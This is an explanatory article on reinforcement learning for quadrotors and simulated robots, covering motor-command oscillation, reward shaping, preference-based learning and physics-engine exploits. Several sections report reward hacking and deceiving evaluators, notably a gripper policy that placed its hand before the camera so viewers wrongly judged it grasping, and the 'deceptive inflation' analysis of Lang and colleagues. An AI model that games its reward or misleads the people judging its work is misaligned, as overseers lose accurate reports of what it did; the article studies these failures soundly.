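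The dragon learned, without instructions, to bank into turns, round off sharp corners and slow down before them. It completed all nine of the more difficult paths when it adjusted its targets, but with fixed targets it could fly only a straight line. A simpler method, which always used the nearest point ahead on the path, completed six of the nine and followed two of those slightly more closely than the dragon did with adjusted targets. On the longest path, the simpler method strayed about 34 times as far on average.

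This flexibility suits animation, where a slightly rounder turn usually looks fine. A racing drone must fly through fixed gates, but it could adjust imaginary targets between them in the same way.

Some manoeuvres remained impossible. The dragon could not dive and then pull up while upside down, because its wings produce no lift in that position, and no small change of target could fix this. It also failed to land. Birds slow down to land by tilting their wings until they stall, which depends on turbulent air behind the wing. The simulator did not model this turbulence, so the dragon could not learn to land that way with any choice of targets.

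## Motor commands that oscillated on real quadrotors

The racing policies in the last section trained with small penalties for abrupt commands. Without such penalties, a policy trained in simulation often learns to raise and lower its motor commands rapidly. The simulated drone still flies accurately, but on a real drone the same commands heat the motors, drain the battery and can cause a crash. Designers can penalise these oscillations in the reward, or design the training algorithm or the network to produce smoother commands.

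### Why the switching costs nothing in simulation

A motor takes time to change speed, and simulators usually model this as a lag. The lag's time constant is the time the motor needs to close about 63 percent of the gap between its actual and commanded speeds. With a time constant of 30 milliseconds, which is plausible for a small drone, a command that swings 30 percent either side of its average 330 times a second changes the motor's speed by only about half a percent. The drone flies almost exactly as it would with a steady command, so a reward for accuracy gives the oscillating and steady commands nearly the same score.

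The electric current behaves differently. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV*, use a standard equation for it:

current = (voltage − speed/k)/resistance

where k is a constant of the motor. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the resistance be 0.1 ohms, the voltage 8 volts and speed/k 7 volts. The current is then 10 amps and the windings give off 10 watts of heat. If the voltage instead alternates between 6 and 10 volts, too fast for the speed to follow, the current alternates between −10 and 30 amps. It still averages 10 amps, so the average turning force is the same, but the heat averages 50 watts. A simulator that models only speed and thrust leaves this heat out.

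The switching can also crash a drone. In *A General Infrastructure and Workflow for Quadrotor Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy may learn to hover by swinging rapidly across its whole command range. This can hold altitude well in a simulator, but fails on a real drone because the motors cannot change speed that quickly. They offer this as advice and do not measure the effect.

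### Neuroflight and RE+AL

*Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) introduced open-source flight software in which a neural network replaces the usual PID controller. The pilot's sticks set the desired rates of rotation, and either controller commands the four motors to achieve them. A PID controller calculates its commands from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

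The same group at Boston University later revised the reward. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, list its five terms, in which motor commands run from 0 to 1:

| Term | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Command change | −100 × the largest change in any motor's command |
| Low power | 1,000 × (1 − average command), only while the rotation error is small |
| Progress | the reduction in rotation error since the last step |
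| Excess command | −1 billion × the amount by which commands exceed 1 |
| Idle motor | −1 billion for each motor switched off while turning |

This reward already penalised abrupt commands, but only weakly. At an average command of 0.34, roughly what the drone needs to hover, the low-power term gives 660 points a step, while a jump of 0.3 in one motor's command subtracts 30. The penalty also counts only the largest change, so once one motor's command jumps, the other three can jump just as far without increasing the penalty.

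Of dozens of policies trained this way, only one was controllable on the real drone. It followed the pilot's commands about as accurately as a tuned PID controller, but it drew 22.87 amps on average, compared with the PID controller's 8.07. The motors overheated, so the team had to limit test flights. The oscillation was strongest at about 330 cycles a second. If the policy issued about 730 commands a second, as its successor did, it was reversing the motor commands at almost every step.

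The policy seems to have been rough even in simulation, although Mysore and colleagues say that this reward consistently produced smooth control there. Their other paper on the same drone, *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), scores roughness by the strength and frequency of the oscillations. The policy scored 3.23 in simulation and 4.3 in flight, while the PID controller scored 0.29 and 0.4. By these figures, the policy was about 11 times rougher than the PID controller even in simulation, where the roughness did no damage.

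The successor, RE+AL, replaced the five terms with three scores between 0 and 1. They measure accuracy, how close the motors stay to 34 percent power, and how little their commands change. The reward is the geometric mean of the three:

reward = (accuracy × power × smoothness)^(1/3)

When reward terms are multiplied, a low score on any one reduces the whole reward, whereas a policy trained on their sum can offset jerky commands with better accuracy. If the commands to all four motors change by 0.3 at every step, the smoothness score is 0.7 and the reward falls by about 11 percent. Under the old reward, the same behaviour reduced the low-power bonus by less than 5 percent.

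When the jet trainer's scores were multiplied, a low score on one goal left little reward for improving the other. The cube root reduces this problem in the RE+AL reward, where an accuracy score of 0.09 multiplies the reward by 0.45 instead of 0.09.

The team also changed the policy's inputs and training. The policy now received its own previous command as an input, since the size of a change in command can't be calculated without it. In training, the desired rotation varied continuously, as it does with a human pilot, instead of jumping to one value and staying there. The team stopped training after about 1 million steps, because policies trained for longer improved in simulation but often flew worse on the drone. Because these changes were made at the same time as the new reward, the results do not show how much the reward contributed.

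Every RE+AL policy could fly the real drone. Their average error was 4.20 degrees per second, compared with 5.01 for the PID controller. The drone drew 5.86 amps under these policies. The strongest remaining oscillation was much smaller and slower, at about 130 cycles a second.

The advantage over PID is modest. The standard deviation across policies was 1.14 degrees per second in error and 3.10 amps in current, so some policies may have done worse than the PID controller. The team tuned that controller with a rule of thumb from 1942, and an experienced engineer might have tuned it better. Some RE+AL policies also lurched in roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw.

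### Setting the penalty on command changes

The simplest remedy is to penalise the difference between successive commands, with either a linear or a squared penalty. If a motor has to go from 0.2 to 0.8, the total linear penalty is the same whether it gets there in one jump or in ten equal steps, while the total squared penalty is ten times as large for the single jump. Both forms discourage rapid alternation, but the squared one also discourages the single sharp command that a flip may need.

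If the penalty is too large, the policy responds too little, like the jet policy that stopped moving its stick. The right size also depends on how strongly the rest of the reward favors accuracy. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, which trains one policy to fly many differently shaped aircraft, illustrates this with its separate rewards for simulation and hardware.

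The weight on command changes rises from 0.1 in the simulation reward to 0.5 in the hardware reward. The accuracy terms change far more. The following figures, calculated from the published formulas, compare a motionless drone exactly on target with one 10 centimetres away:

| | Simulation reward | Hardware reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step on target | 37.75 | 21.75 |
| Reward per step 10 cm away | 27.19 | 20.93 |
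| Gain from correcting the error | 10.56 | 0.82 |
| Penalty per unit of command change | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Command change that would cancel the gain | 106 units | 1.6 units |

Relative to a 10-centimetre error, the hardware reward therefore penalizes abrupt commands about 65 times as heavily as the simulation reward does, although the penalty's weight is only 5 times as large. Most of the difference comes from a bonus for flying steadily close to the target, which falls steeply with distance in the simulation reward and gently in the hardware one.

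The team says the smoother reward was important for robust flight. Its use also means that the paper's simulated and real results come from different policies. Average position error was 8 centimetres in simulation and between 13 and 21 centimetres on three real six-rotor aircraft. The policy flown on the real aircraft was also trained with sensor noise and delays, so the reward accounts for only part of that difference.

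### Smoothness in the training loss

A reward teaches smoothness indirectly, through trial and error. But smoothness depends only on how the network turns observations into commands, so the training program can calculate it and adjust the network directly. Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), the method in Mysore and colleagues' paper on regularising policies, does this by subtracting two terms from the quantity that training maximises:

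J − λ₁ × |π(s) − π(s′)| − λ₂ × |π(s) − π(s̃)|

J is the learning algorithm's usual objective, π(s) is the command the policy issues in state s, and s′ is the next state. The first term keeps successive commands close together. The second makes similar states produce similar commands, so that sensor noise does not carry over into the motor commands. In that term, s̃ is s with a small random error added, about the size of the expected sensor noise.

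The team first tried CAPS on a very simple problem, in which each command is added to a number that has to reach a target. The best command is the remaining distance. Learners trained without CAPS pushed hard in one direction or the other, overshooting back and forth. In this problem the oscillation lost reward, because it kept them off the target. The team suspects that learners pick up the oscillation early and then get stuck. Learners trained with CAPS came close to the best policy.

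For the drone, the team kept Neuroflight's learning algorithm and network but reduced the reward to rotation error and a minimum thrust. The table gives results from real flights. The RE+AL figures come from the group's other paper, which reports identical results for the PID controller and Neuroflight.

| Controller | Error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
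| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 | not given |
| First CAPS term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second CAPS term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both CAPS terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79 percent less current than Neuroflight and 40 percent less than the PID controller. Its error was nearly double the PID controller's, but the team considered that acceptable for real flight. RE+AL was more than twice as accurate as CAPS and drew only one more amp. The reward-based remedy therefore looks better on this drone, although the two methods also differed in what the policy observed and how it trained.

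The policies trained with only the first term were smooth in the simulator, with a roughness of 0.056, but about 20 times rougher in flight. A policy can therefore learn to keep its commands steady in a clean simulator and still react sharply to real sensor noise. The second term reduces that sensitivity, but policies trained with only that term tracked poorly.

Filtering the commands removes rapid changes but also adds a delay, which a network trained without the filter has not learned to account for. In the simple number problem, two kinds of filter caused overshoot and a third made the network lose control completely. Training with the filter in place worked on simple tasks, provided the network also received its recent history as input, but the team could not get this to work on the drone.

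### Limits on how sharply the network responds

Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TACO*, restrict the network itself, using a method called spectral normalisation. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by a matrix of weights. The matrix's largest singular value is the most by which that layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. After every training update, the program calculates this value for each layer and, if it exceeds a limit k, shrinks the weights. The functions between the layers cannot magnify differences, so a network with L layers satisfies

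|π(s₁) − π(s₂)| ≤ kᴸ × c × |s₁ − s₂|

where c accounts for the scaling of inputs and outputs. With k at 1.5 and three layers, for example, a sensor error can grow by a factor of at most 3.4 before scaling. CAPS only encourages smoothness around the states the learner visits, while this limit applies everywhere, including where a sharp response would be useful.

The team tested the limit's effect in simulation by turning a drone away from its desired heading. Without the limit, the policy quickly commanded extreme turn rates and also rolled and pitched the drone, which does nothing to correct its heading. With the limit, it turned the drone more gently and did not command roll or pitch. A stricter limit reduced the maximum turn rate. When the drone faced exactly the wrong way, the limited policy commanded no turn because left and right were equally good. Any small disturbance would start the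 drone turning, but slowly.

TACO's reward multiplies scores for quantities such as position, heading and speed, and has no penalty for changing commands. A policy trained with this reward flew a real 0.46-kilogram drone in circles with a radius of 1.2 metres while the commanded speed rose to 5 metres per second. Circling at that speed takes a sideways acceleration of about twice gravity. The drone held the circle, but its rate of turn oscillated slightly. In another test, it completed 14 flips in 6.6 seconds and strayed only about 5 centimetres from its plane of rotation.

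Yin and colleagues compared the learned policy's circles with those flown by a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans the next few moments of flight. The policy held its speed more accurately in all eight tests. At 4 metres per second in one direction, its typical speed error was 0.14 metres per second and the controller's was 0.83. The policy also held the radius more accurately in seven tests. In the eighth, at 4 metres per second in the opposite direction, its radius error was 12 centimetres and the controller's was 9. The controller used a linear approximation of the drone's motion, so a stronger version might have narrowed the gap.

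These flights show that a network with limited sensitivity can still perform aggressive aerobatics, but they are weaker evidence that the limit was necessary. On the real drone, the team compared flight with and without the limit only while hovering. A plot shows smoother thrust commands with the limit, but the team doesn't quantify the difference. The policy's task was also easier than Neuroflight's. It issued 100 commands a second for total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller running ten times as fast set the motors. According to Mysore and colleagues, networks that issue commands much faster than the machine can respond seem more prone to oscillate.

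### What randomisation repairs

Domain randomisation may not make these remedies unnecessary, because its effectiveness depends on the ranges, which designers usually base on measurements. Wang and Zhao based the simulated sensor noise on the accuracy of their real sensors, and varied the physical parameters they had measured on their aircraft. They kept the noise and aerodynamic uncertainty at their lowest for the first tenth of training, then raised them steadily until the halfway point. Yin and colleagues also widened their ranges as training progressed. A later section covers ranges proposed by language models.

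Measuring first matters because a range centred on the wrong value may exclude the real machine's value. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) describes a network that commands a drone's motors directly. It attributes a gap between simulated and real flight to inaccurate motor time constants, and recommends measuring the motor and propeller together on a test bench.

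The policy for many aircraft needed much wider ranges to cover differences between machines as well as measurement errors. Mass ran from 20 grams to 2 kilograms and the motors' time constant from 10 to 60 milliseconds. Many random combinations could not fly properly, so the team kept a six-rotor design only if it could hover, produce 2.5 times its weight in thrust and rotate quickly about every axis. About 40 percent passed.

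Randomisation alone was not enough for such a wide range of designs. A policy that had to infer the aircraft's design from its motion completed a test course with 38 percent of simulated six-rotor designs. This rose to 85 percent when the policy also received a description of the design. When a separate policy was trained for each design, 98 percent of the designs completed the course.

Randomisation makes a policy less dependent on any one value of the parameters it varies, but it does not add a missing penalty to the reward. Across the range of motor time constants above, the 330-cycle oscillation from the earlier example changes motor speed by 0.2 to 1.4 percent. If rapid switching barely lowers the reward on each simulated drone, it barely lowers the average reward, which is what the learner maximises.

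Some kinds of randomisation may still help. If the simulation includes realistic delays or sensor noise, a policy that reacts too sharply can make the drone unstable even in simulation, which lowers its reward. Random pushes can instead encourage sharp reactions, because fast corrections then earn more reward, as the shaking controller of Saj and colleagues suggests.

### A variable-pitch aircraft on a rail

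Wang and Zhao combined most of these methods on an aircraft with two propellers that can reverse their thrust, like the Stanford helicopter's rotor. The aircraft was mounted on a frame with sliding rails and could move only in a vertical plane. They limited the network's sensitivity, as in TACO, and left the fast adjustments to a conventional controller.

The reward included a running total of past position errors, similar to the orientation term the Stanford group used for its helicopter. The policy also observed this total. In 100 simulated trials with noise and random starting states, the full method failed twice and the basic version failed eight times. The full method also reduced the average position error from 3.5 to 1.7 centimetres.

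The policy flipped the real aircraft upside down without further training, but a steady position error remained. The team attributes this error to the rails, which tended to stick when the policy commanded only a small thrust. A policy that avoids strong commands near its target has difficulty freeing a stuck slider, so smooth control may have made the problem worse. The team's simulator included the frame but evidently not this friction.

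In a second manoeuvre, the aircraft rolled until it was vertical and then returned to its hovering position. The simulated aircraft could do this only after the team raised its thrust to 2.5 times its weight, more than the real one could produce. The real aircraft still completed the manoeuvre, with larger errors, because its frame bent and sprang back. Wang and Zhao see this as a sign of the policy's robustness, but it could equally have been luck, since the policy had never trained with a flexible frame. They do not report how much the motor commands oscillated in either manoeuvre, so the flights provide little evidence about which of their precautions mattered.

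### Loophole or omitted cost

Under the broad definition of Krakovna and colleagues, a policy that flies accurately while overheating its motors is gaming its specification, because it satisfies the stated objective without giving the designer a drone that can stay in the air. The CoastRunners boat scored more by circling than it could have by racing, but an oscillating drone may have no such advantage. If the reward measures only accuracy, oscillating and smooth policies score about the same, and chance or the details of training determine which one the learner finds.

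Neuroflight's results fit this second description. In simulation, its policy had an average error of 7.30 degrees per second, while the much smoother RE+AL policies averaged 6.75, so good tracking did not require rough commands. The old reward penalised command changes, so a smooth policy with the same accuracy and power would have scored higher, but the learner had not found one. Neuroflight's oscillation therefore came partly from too weak a penalty on command changes and partly from poor learning.

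In other cases, rapid corrections may slightly improve accuracy in the simulator, so the reward favours them. The generalist policy's simulation reward could have this effect, because it increases so much as the last few centimetres of error disappear. A stronger learning algorithm would then probably make the oscillation worse, whereas it might have stopped the oscillation in Neuroflight.

A designer can check for oscillation before flight by measuring the roughness of the simulated motor commands, which would have revealed the problem in Neuroflight's policy. The simulation needs realistic sensor noise, because without it the policies trained with only the first CAPS term would have passed.

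## Rewards learned from human judgement: a drone's loop and a gripper

A program can easily measure how rough a motor command is, but a formula for a graceful loop is much harder to write. The Stanford group avoided this problem by tracking flights that expert pilots had demonstrated. Preference-based reinforcement learning requires less human skill. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each, a program fits a reward to these choices, and the policy trains on that reward. The reward is still a proxy, because it measures what looks good to the viewer.

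### Fitting a reward to choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to modern neural networks. A reward model, separate from the policy network, assigns a reward to each time step. Three processes run in parallel. The policy practises and is trained to maximise the predicted rewards. A person compares pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model is trained to fit the choices collected so far.

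The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which resembles the rating system for chess players. If the predicted rewards in clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Suppose the model gives clip A a total reward of 3 and clip B a total reward of 2. It predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. If people shown many such pairs pick A 80 times in 100, the best-fitting gap between the totals is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points.

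If people always pick A, the gap can grow without limit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that they answer at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps the predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent however large the gap becomes.

These probabilities depend only on differences between clips, so adding a point to every step changes nothing when both clips have the same length. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that even unlimited choices by a viewer who sees everything determine the return only up to a constant. The constant is harmless in episodes of fixed length, but in the jet example it determined whether ending an episode early was worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for another reason. An ending gives the learner information about the task that no viewer provided.

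With about 700 comparisons, their policies nearly matched ones trained on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. They also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, using about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that writing a reward for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a much less elegant flip. The team made the choices and also judged the flips, so the evidence is better for the method's speed than for the elegance of the result.

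The team had to keep collecting comparisons during training because the early clips taught the reward model only part of the task. When the team collected them all at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### The gripper that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's post also describes a robot hand that had to grasp objects in a simulator while viewers watched from a single camera. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand appeared to be holding the object when it was not.

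This behaviour could develop without the policy representing the camera or the viewer. Early in training, some movements would have put the hand in front of the object by chance. If viewers preferred those clips, the reward model learned to score such positions highly, and training made them more common. A real grasp might have looked just as good, but closing the fingers around an object takes much finer control than moving the hand into the line of sight. As with the upside-down brick, the learner probably found an easier way to earn a similar reward.

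The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge, so viewers could tell a hand in front of an object from a hand around it. Dharna and colleagues group this case with flawed rewards, such as the CoastRunners score, but the fix changed what viewers saw, not the formula that turned their choices into rewards. OpenAI does not report how often the policy put the hand in front of the object, or how well it grasped objects after the fix. The post is therefore good evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but little evidence of how common it is.

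### A hand-written reward for a power loop

Merk, Geles and colleagues have since used preference learning to teach a real quadrotor to fly power loops, vertical circles in which the drone is upside down at the top. Their paper, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2026), is a revision of *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025). Most of the team works at the University of Zurich, which also developed Swift.

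For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand:

reward = 0.5 × s − 3 × d − command penalties

Here s is the drone's speed around the circle, capped at a maximum, and d is its distance from the vertical plane of the loop. Each command penalty is a weight times (|h| + h²), where h is the rapidly changing part of the command. The weight is 0.008 for rotation commands and 0.0001 for thrust. If the units are metres and seconds, a drone circling at 5 metres per second earns 2.5 points a step, provided that speed is below the maximum, and loses 0.3 points for being 10 centimetres out of the plane.

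The reward has no term for being upside down, but the drone has to turn over if it flies the loop fast enough. At the top of a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres, for example, a drone flying faster than about 3.8 metres per second needs more downward acceleration than gravity provides, so its rotors must push it towards the ground.

The printed formula also has no term for the size of the loop. A drone circling at a radius of 2 metres gets the same reward as one circling at 1 metre if they fly at the same speed. A person might care about the loop's size and whether it looks round and evenly timed.

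### Five reward models and their disagreements

The team's method is called Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC). It trains five reward models and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For every time step, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of their five predictions. The means add up to a total m for the clip, and the squared standard deviations add up to s². The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

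P(1) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose clip 1 leads by 1 point. If each total has a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction is 92 percent. If each has a standard deviation of 2, it falls to 64 percent. The same lead therefore counts for less when the models disagree.

If all five models agreed exactly, the formula would treat even a tiny lead as certain. REC discourages this with a training penalty that keeps the average standard deviation per step close to 0.05. It also makes two other changes:

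- The policy receives a random bonus that tends to be larger where the models disagree, which encourages it to explore those situations.
- Before each round of retraining, the program tests the models on the newest choices and restarts the worst one from scratch.

The formula optimistically assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A model that overrates fast flight will probably do so throughout a clip. At 50 steps a second, a 1.25-second clip has about 62 steps. If the error at each step has a standard deviation of 0.05, the total error has a standard deviation of about 0.4 when errors are independent, but 3.1 when the same error persists throughout the clip. REC may therefore considerably underestimate the uncertainty in its predictions.

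### Scores from three training runs

Merk and colleagues first tested REC with a program in place of a person. The program chose whichever clip earned more under the hand-written reward, and each preference method received 1,000 of these choices. The researchers also ran the test on a simulated walking figure. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the best scores from three training runs.

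| Training method | Power loop | Walking figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 ± 190.8 | 930.7 ± 12.0 |
| Standard preference learning | 238.9 ± 157.5 | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| With uncertainty in the formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 153.9 ± 174.2 | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| With restarts as well (full REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 | 815.1 ± 43.3 |

On the power loop, REC reached 88 percent of the score obtained with the hand-written reward, compared with 55 percent for standard preference learning. This is weak evidence because it comes from three runs with widely spread scores. REC's lead of 143.5 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. In the 2025 version, Merk and colleagues say that the variation prevented them from showing statistical significance across all conditions. The evidence from the walking figure is stronger,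 since REC's lead there is nearly four times its standard error.

The spread is probably there because the manoeuvre is hard to discover. Many policies never got beyond an initial half-flip, and one stuck run can lower a three-run average. This also affected the hand-written reward, which had the widest spread. A curriculum like the one that started drones close to an upside-down gate might help, and the team suggests trying one.

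The results are also too noisy to show which parts of REC matter. Merk and colleagues credit the uncertainty formula and the exploration bonus with the largest gains. But on the power loop, adding the bonus lowered the average by 127 points, and adding restarts then raised it by 228. On the walking figure, the bonus raised the score and the restarts slightly lowered it.

In this experiment, the hand-written reward both generated the choices and scored the policies. The experiment tests how well each method can recover a known reward from comparisons, not whether people prefer the resulting flights.

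### How often the reward and a person agreed

The team then replaced the program with one human viewer, who saw 1,064 pairs of clips and could not judge 64 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The table compares the remaining 1,000 answers with the choices implied by the hand-written reward.

| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
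| Reward favoured clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward favoured clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding the 76 ties, the reward and this person agreed on 323 + 238 = 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 percent. That is only a little better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for 924 independent choices.

Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the reward, which they say does not capture qualities that people notice, such as smoothness and timing. They may be right, but the figure does not establish this. It could come from a person who consistently ranked about 39 percent of pairs differently from the reward, or from one who shared the reward's ranking on about 21 percent of pairs and guessed on the rest. The team could have distinguished between these explanations by showing the same person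 some pairs twice, or by asking a second person. They recommend using several viewers in future.

Some of the choices were probably close to guesses. About a fifth of the comparisons came at the start, before the policy had learned anything from the viewer. It was then training on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and its flights may have looked equally aimless. The program also chose many later pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and these are likely to be harder to judge than average. The hand-written reward ranks one clip above the other even when their scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

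The clips were also short, at 1.25 seconds. A loop with a radius of 1.5 metres takes about 1.6 seconds at 6 metres per second, so a clip would show only part of it. A person judging smoothness or timing might need to see the whole manoeuvre.

The table also shows that the person chose the first clip 56 percent of the time, and agreed with the reward on 66 percent of pairs when the reward favoured the first clip but on only 55 percent when it favoured the second. If the program showed the clips in random order, this suggests a slight habit of picking the first one, which would lower the agreement even if the reward had no fault. The paper does not give the order, so the first clips may instead have been better on average.

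In a more direct test, people would compare finished loops from a policy trained on the hand-written reward with those from a policy trained on human choices, without knowing which was which. Merk and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Loops on the real drone

The team flew four policies on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. One had trained on the hand-written reward, two on the program's choices (one using the standard method, the other REC), and one on the person's choices using REC. Each policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates 50 times a second. All four flew continuous power loops.

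These flights are good evidence that a policy can learn real aerobatics from one person's choices. They do not show that REC works better on hardware, because the standard method succeeded too. The team also selected which version of each policy to fly, taking the one with the highest simulated score for three policies and having the viewer pick by eye for the fourth. The paper does not report the number of attempts or crashes.

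Choosing the final version by eye may have mattered, because it would have given the viewer a chance to reject one that exploited a flaw in the reward model. The published settings suggest that the viewer's comparisons all came within roughly the first 4 million of 30 million training steps. If so, the policy spent most of its training on a reward model that was no longer being corrected, much like the Pong policy.

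A fifth policy learned a vertical figure-eight from human choices alone, with the same training settings, and flew it on the real drone. The method's main practical advantage is that the team did not have to write a reward for this manoeuvre. They still had to decide how to show the flights, and according to the 2025 version, placing the camera already requires some idea of how the finished manoeuvre should look.

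### What the camera leaves out

Merk and colleagues warn that viewers can judge the shape and smoothness of a flight but cannot directly see rotation rates, thrust commands or energy use. A policy trained on their choices may therefore look good while controlling the drone poorly. The hand-written reward penalised rapidly changing commands to protect the hardware, and the viewer's choices don't reliably replace that penalty. Commands can alternate violently while the drone flies almost normally, as the overheating motors on earlier quadrotors showed. The team doesn't report how smooth the commands were or how much power the drone used.

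Christiano and colleagues had met the same limitation in 2017. Their standard robotics tasks penalised large joint torques, which viewers cannot see. They removed the penalty, which made the comparison with human choices fairer. On a real robot, large torques wear out the joints even if the reward does not penalise them.

The gripper's viewers could not see whether the hand was holding the object, which was the task, so the policy gained reward when they mistakenly approved. The drone's viewers can see whether it flies a loop, but not how much the loop strains the motors. Their judgements don't reward rough commands in themselves, but they don't penalize them either, so the policy may use any amount of power to make a loop look slightly better.

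Depth could cause a problem more like the gripper's. If the camera faces the loop squarely, a drone can drift towards or away from the camera and still seem to fly a neat circle. The hand-written reward subtracts 1.5 points a step for a drift of 50 centimetres, but a viewer might barely notice the drift. This could also explain some of the disagreement between the viewer and the reward. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that judgements depend on the camera angle, but do not say that any policy exploited this.

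Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a flight as the amount by which the viewer's estimate of its return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. If a grasp is worth 1 point and a viewer is 90 percent sure that an empty hand is holding the object, the overestimation error is 0.9. The underestimation error is the reverse. They prove that, under certain conditions, if training on partial views produces a policy that is not truly the best, that policy differs from the best one in at least one of two ways. It increases the average overestimation error, which they call deceptive inflation, or it reduces underestimation while lowering the true return, which they call overjustification.

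The empty hand is an example of deceptive inflation. A drone that uses far more power than the viewer assumes would be another, even though the viewer has judged the loop correctly. An example of overjustification would be a gripper that grasps an object properly, then wastes time turning it towards the camera to show the grasp.

Lang and colleagues also show that a program can sometimes correct for a viewer's blind spots if it has an accurate model of what the viewer believes about the hidden parts. In other cases, the viewer's choices remain ambiguous no matter how much data is collected. If two drones appear to fly the same loop on the screen but one uses twice the power, a viewer who sees only the screen has no basis for choosing between them.

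Merk and colleagues suggest showing each flight from several angles and adding measurements of the controls to the picture. The extra views would serve the same purpose as the gripper's white lines. For the controls, it may be simpler to supplement the learned reward with a hand-written penalty on abrupt changes in thrust and rotation commands. A program can measure these changes exactly, and the viewer would then only need to judge the loop.

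## Simulated bodies that exploited their physics engine

Extra camera views and penalties can improve a reward, but a policy can still exploit the simulator. In the following cases, the reward was reasonable, but the simulator allowed a solution the designers had not expected. Some of these solutions break the laws of physics and would fail on a real machine, while others are physically possible but unwanted and could carry over to hardware.

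Most of the first-hand accounts come from Dharna and colleagues, who say that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of how common it is, including in newer simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor (GPU). The experiments date from 2002 to about 2023, but in 2024 a learning algorithm playing NetHack found a loophole that earlier ones had missed in the same environment.

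### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The players were spheres that could move, turn, grab objects and lock them in place, and the arena contained boxes, ramps and walls. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent, the hiders could prepare while the seekers could not move, and neither team earned any reward. On each later step, the hiders gained 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

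After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had not foreseen this "box surfing".

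The flaw was in how the players moved. A movement command applied a force directly to the player's body, whether or not it was touching the ground, without applying an opposite force to anything else. Grabbing a box attached the player to it, so a player on top of a box could push itself forward and take the box along. A person cannot do this, because people walk by pushing backwards on whatever is underfoot. Someone standing on a box and holding it pushes it backwards with their feet and forwards with their hands, and the two forces cancel.

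A real walking or wheeled robot could not surf on a box for the same reason. A drone might be able to, because its propellers push against the air. If it were strong enough, it could grip a box and drag it along.

The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter, but their reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues do not report changing the movement rule. A direct repair would apply the movement force only when a player touches a surface, and apply an equal and opposite force to that surface.

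Randomising the arena did not remove the loophole. The researchers varied the number of players, the number and shape of the boxes, and the layout of the walls, but the movement rule that made box surfing possible stayed the same in every version. With the most variation, the players went through all six stages of strategy, including box surfing and the defence against it, but they reached only two stages with the least variation.

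### Ramps pushed through walls

The hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it went through the wall. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that the seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

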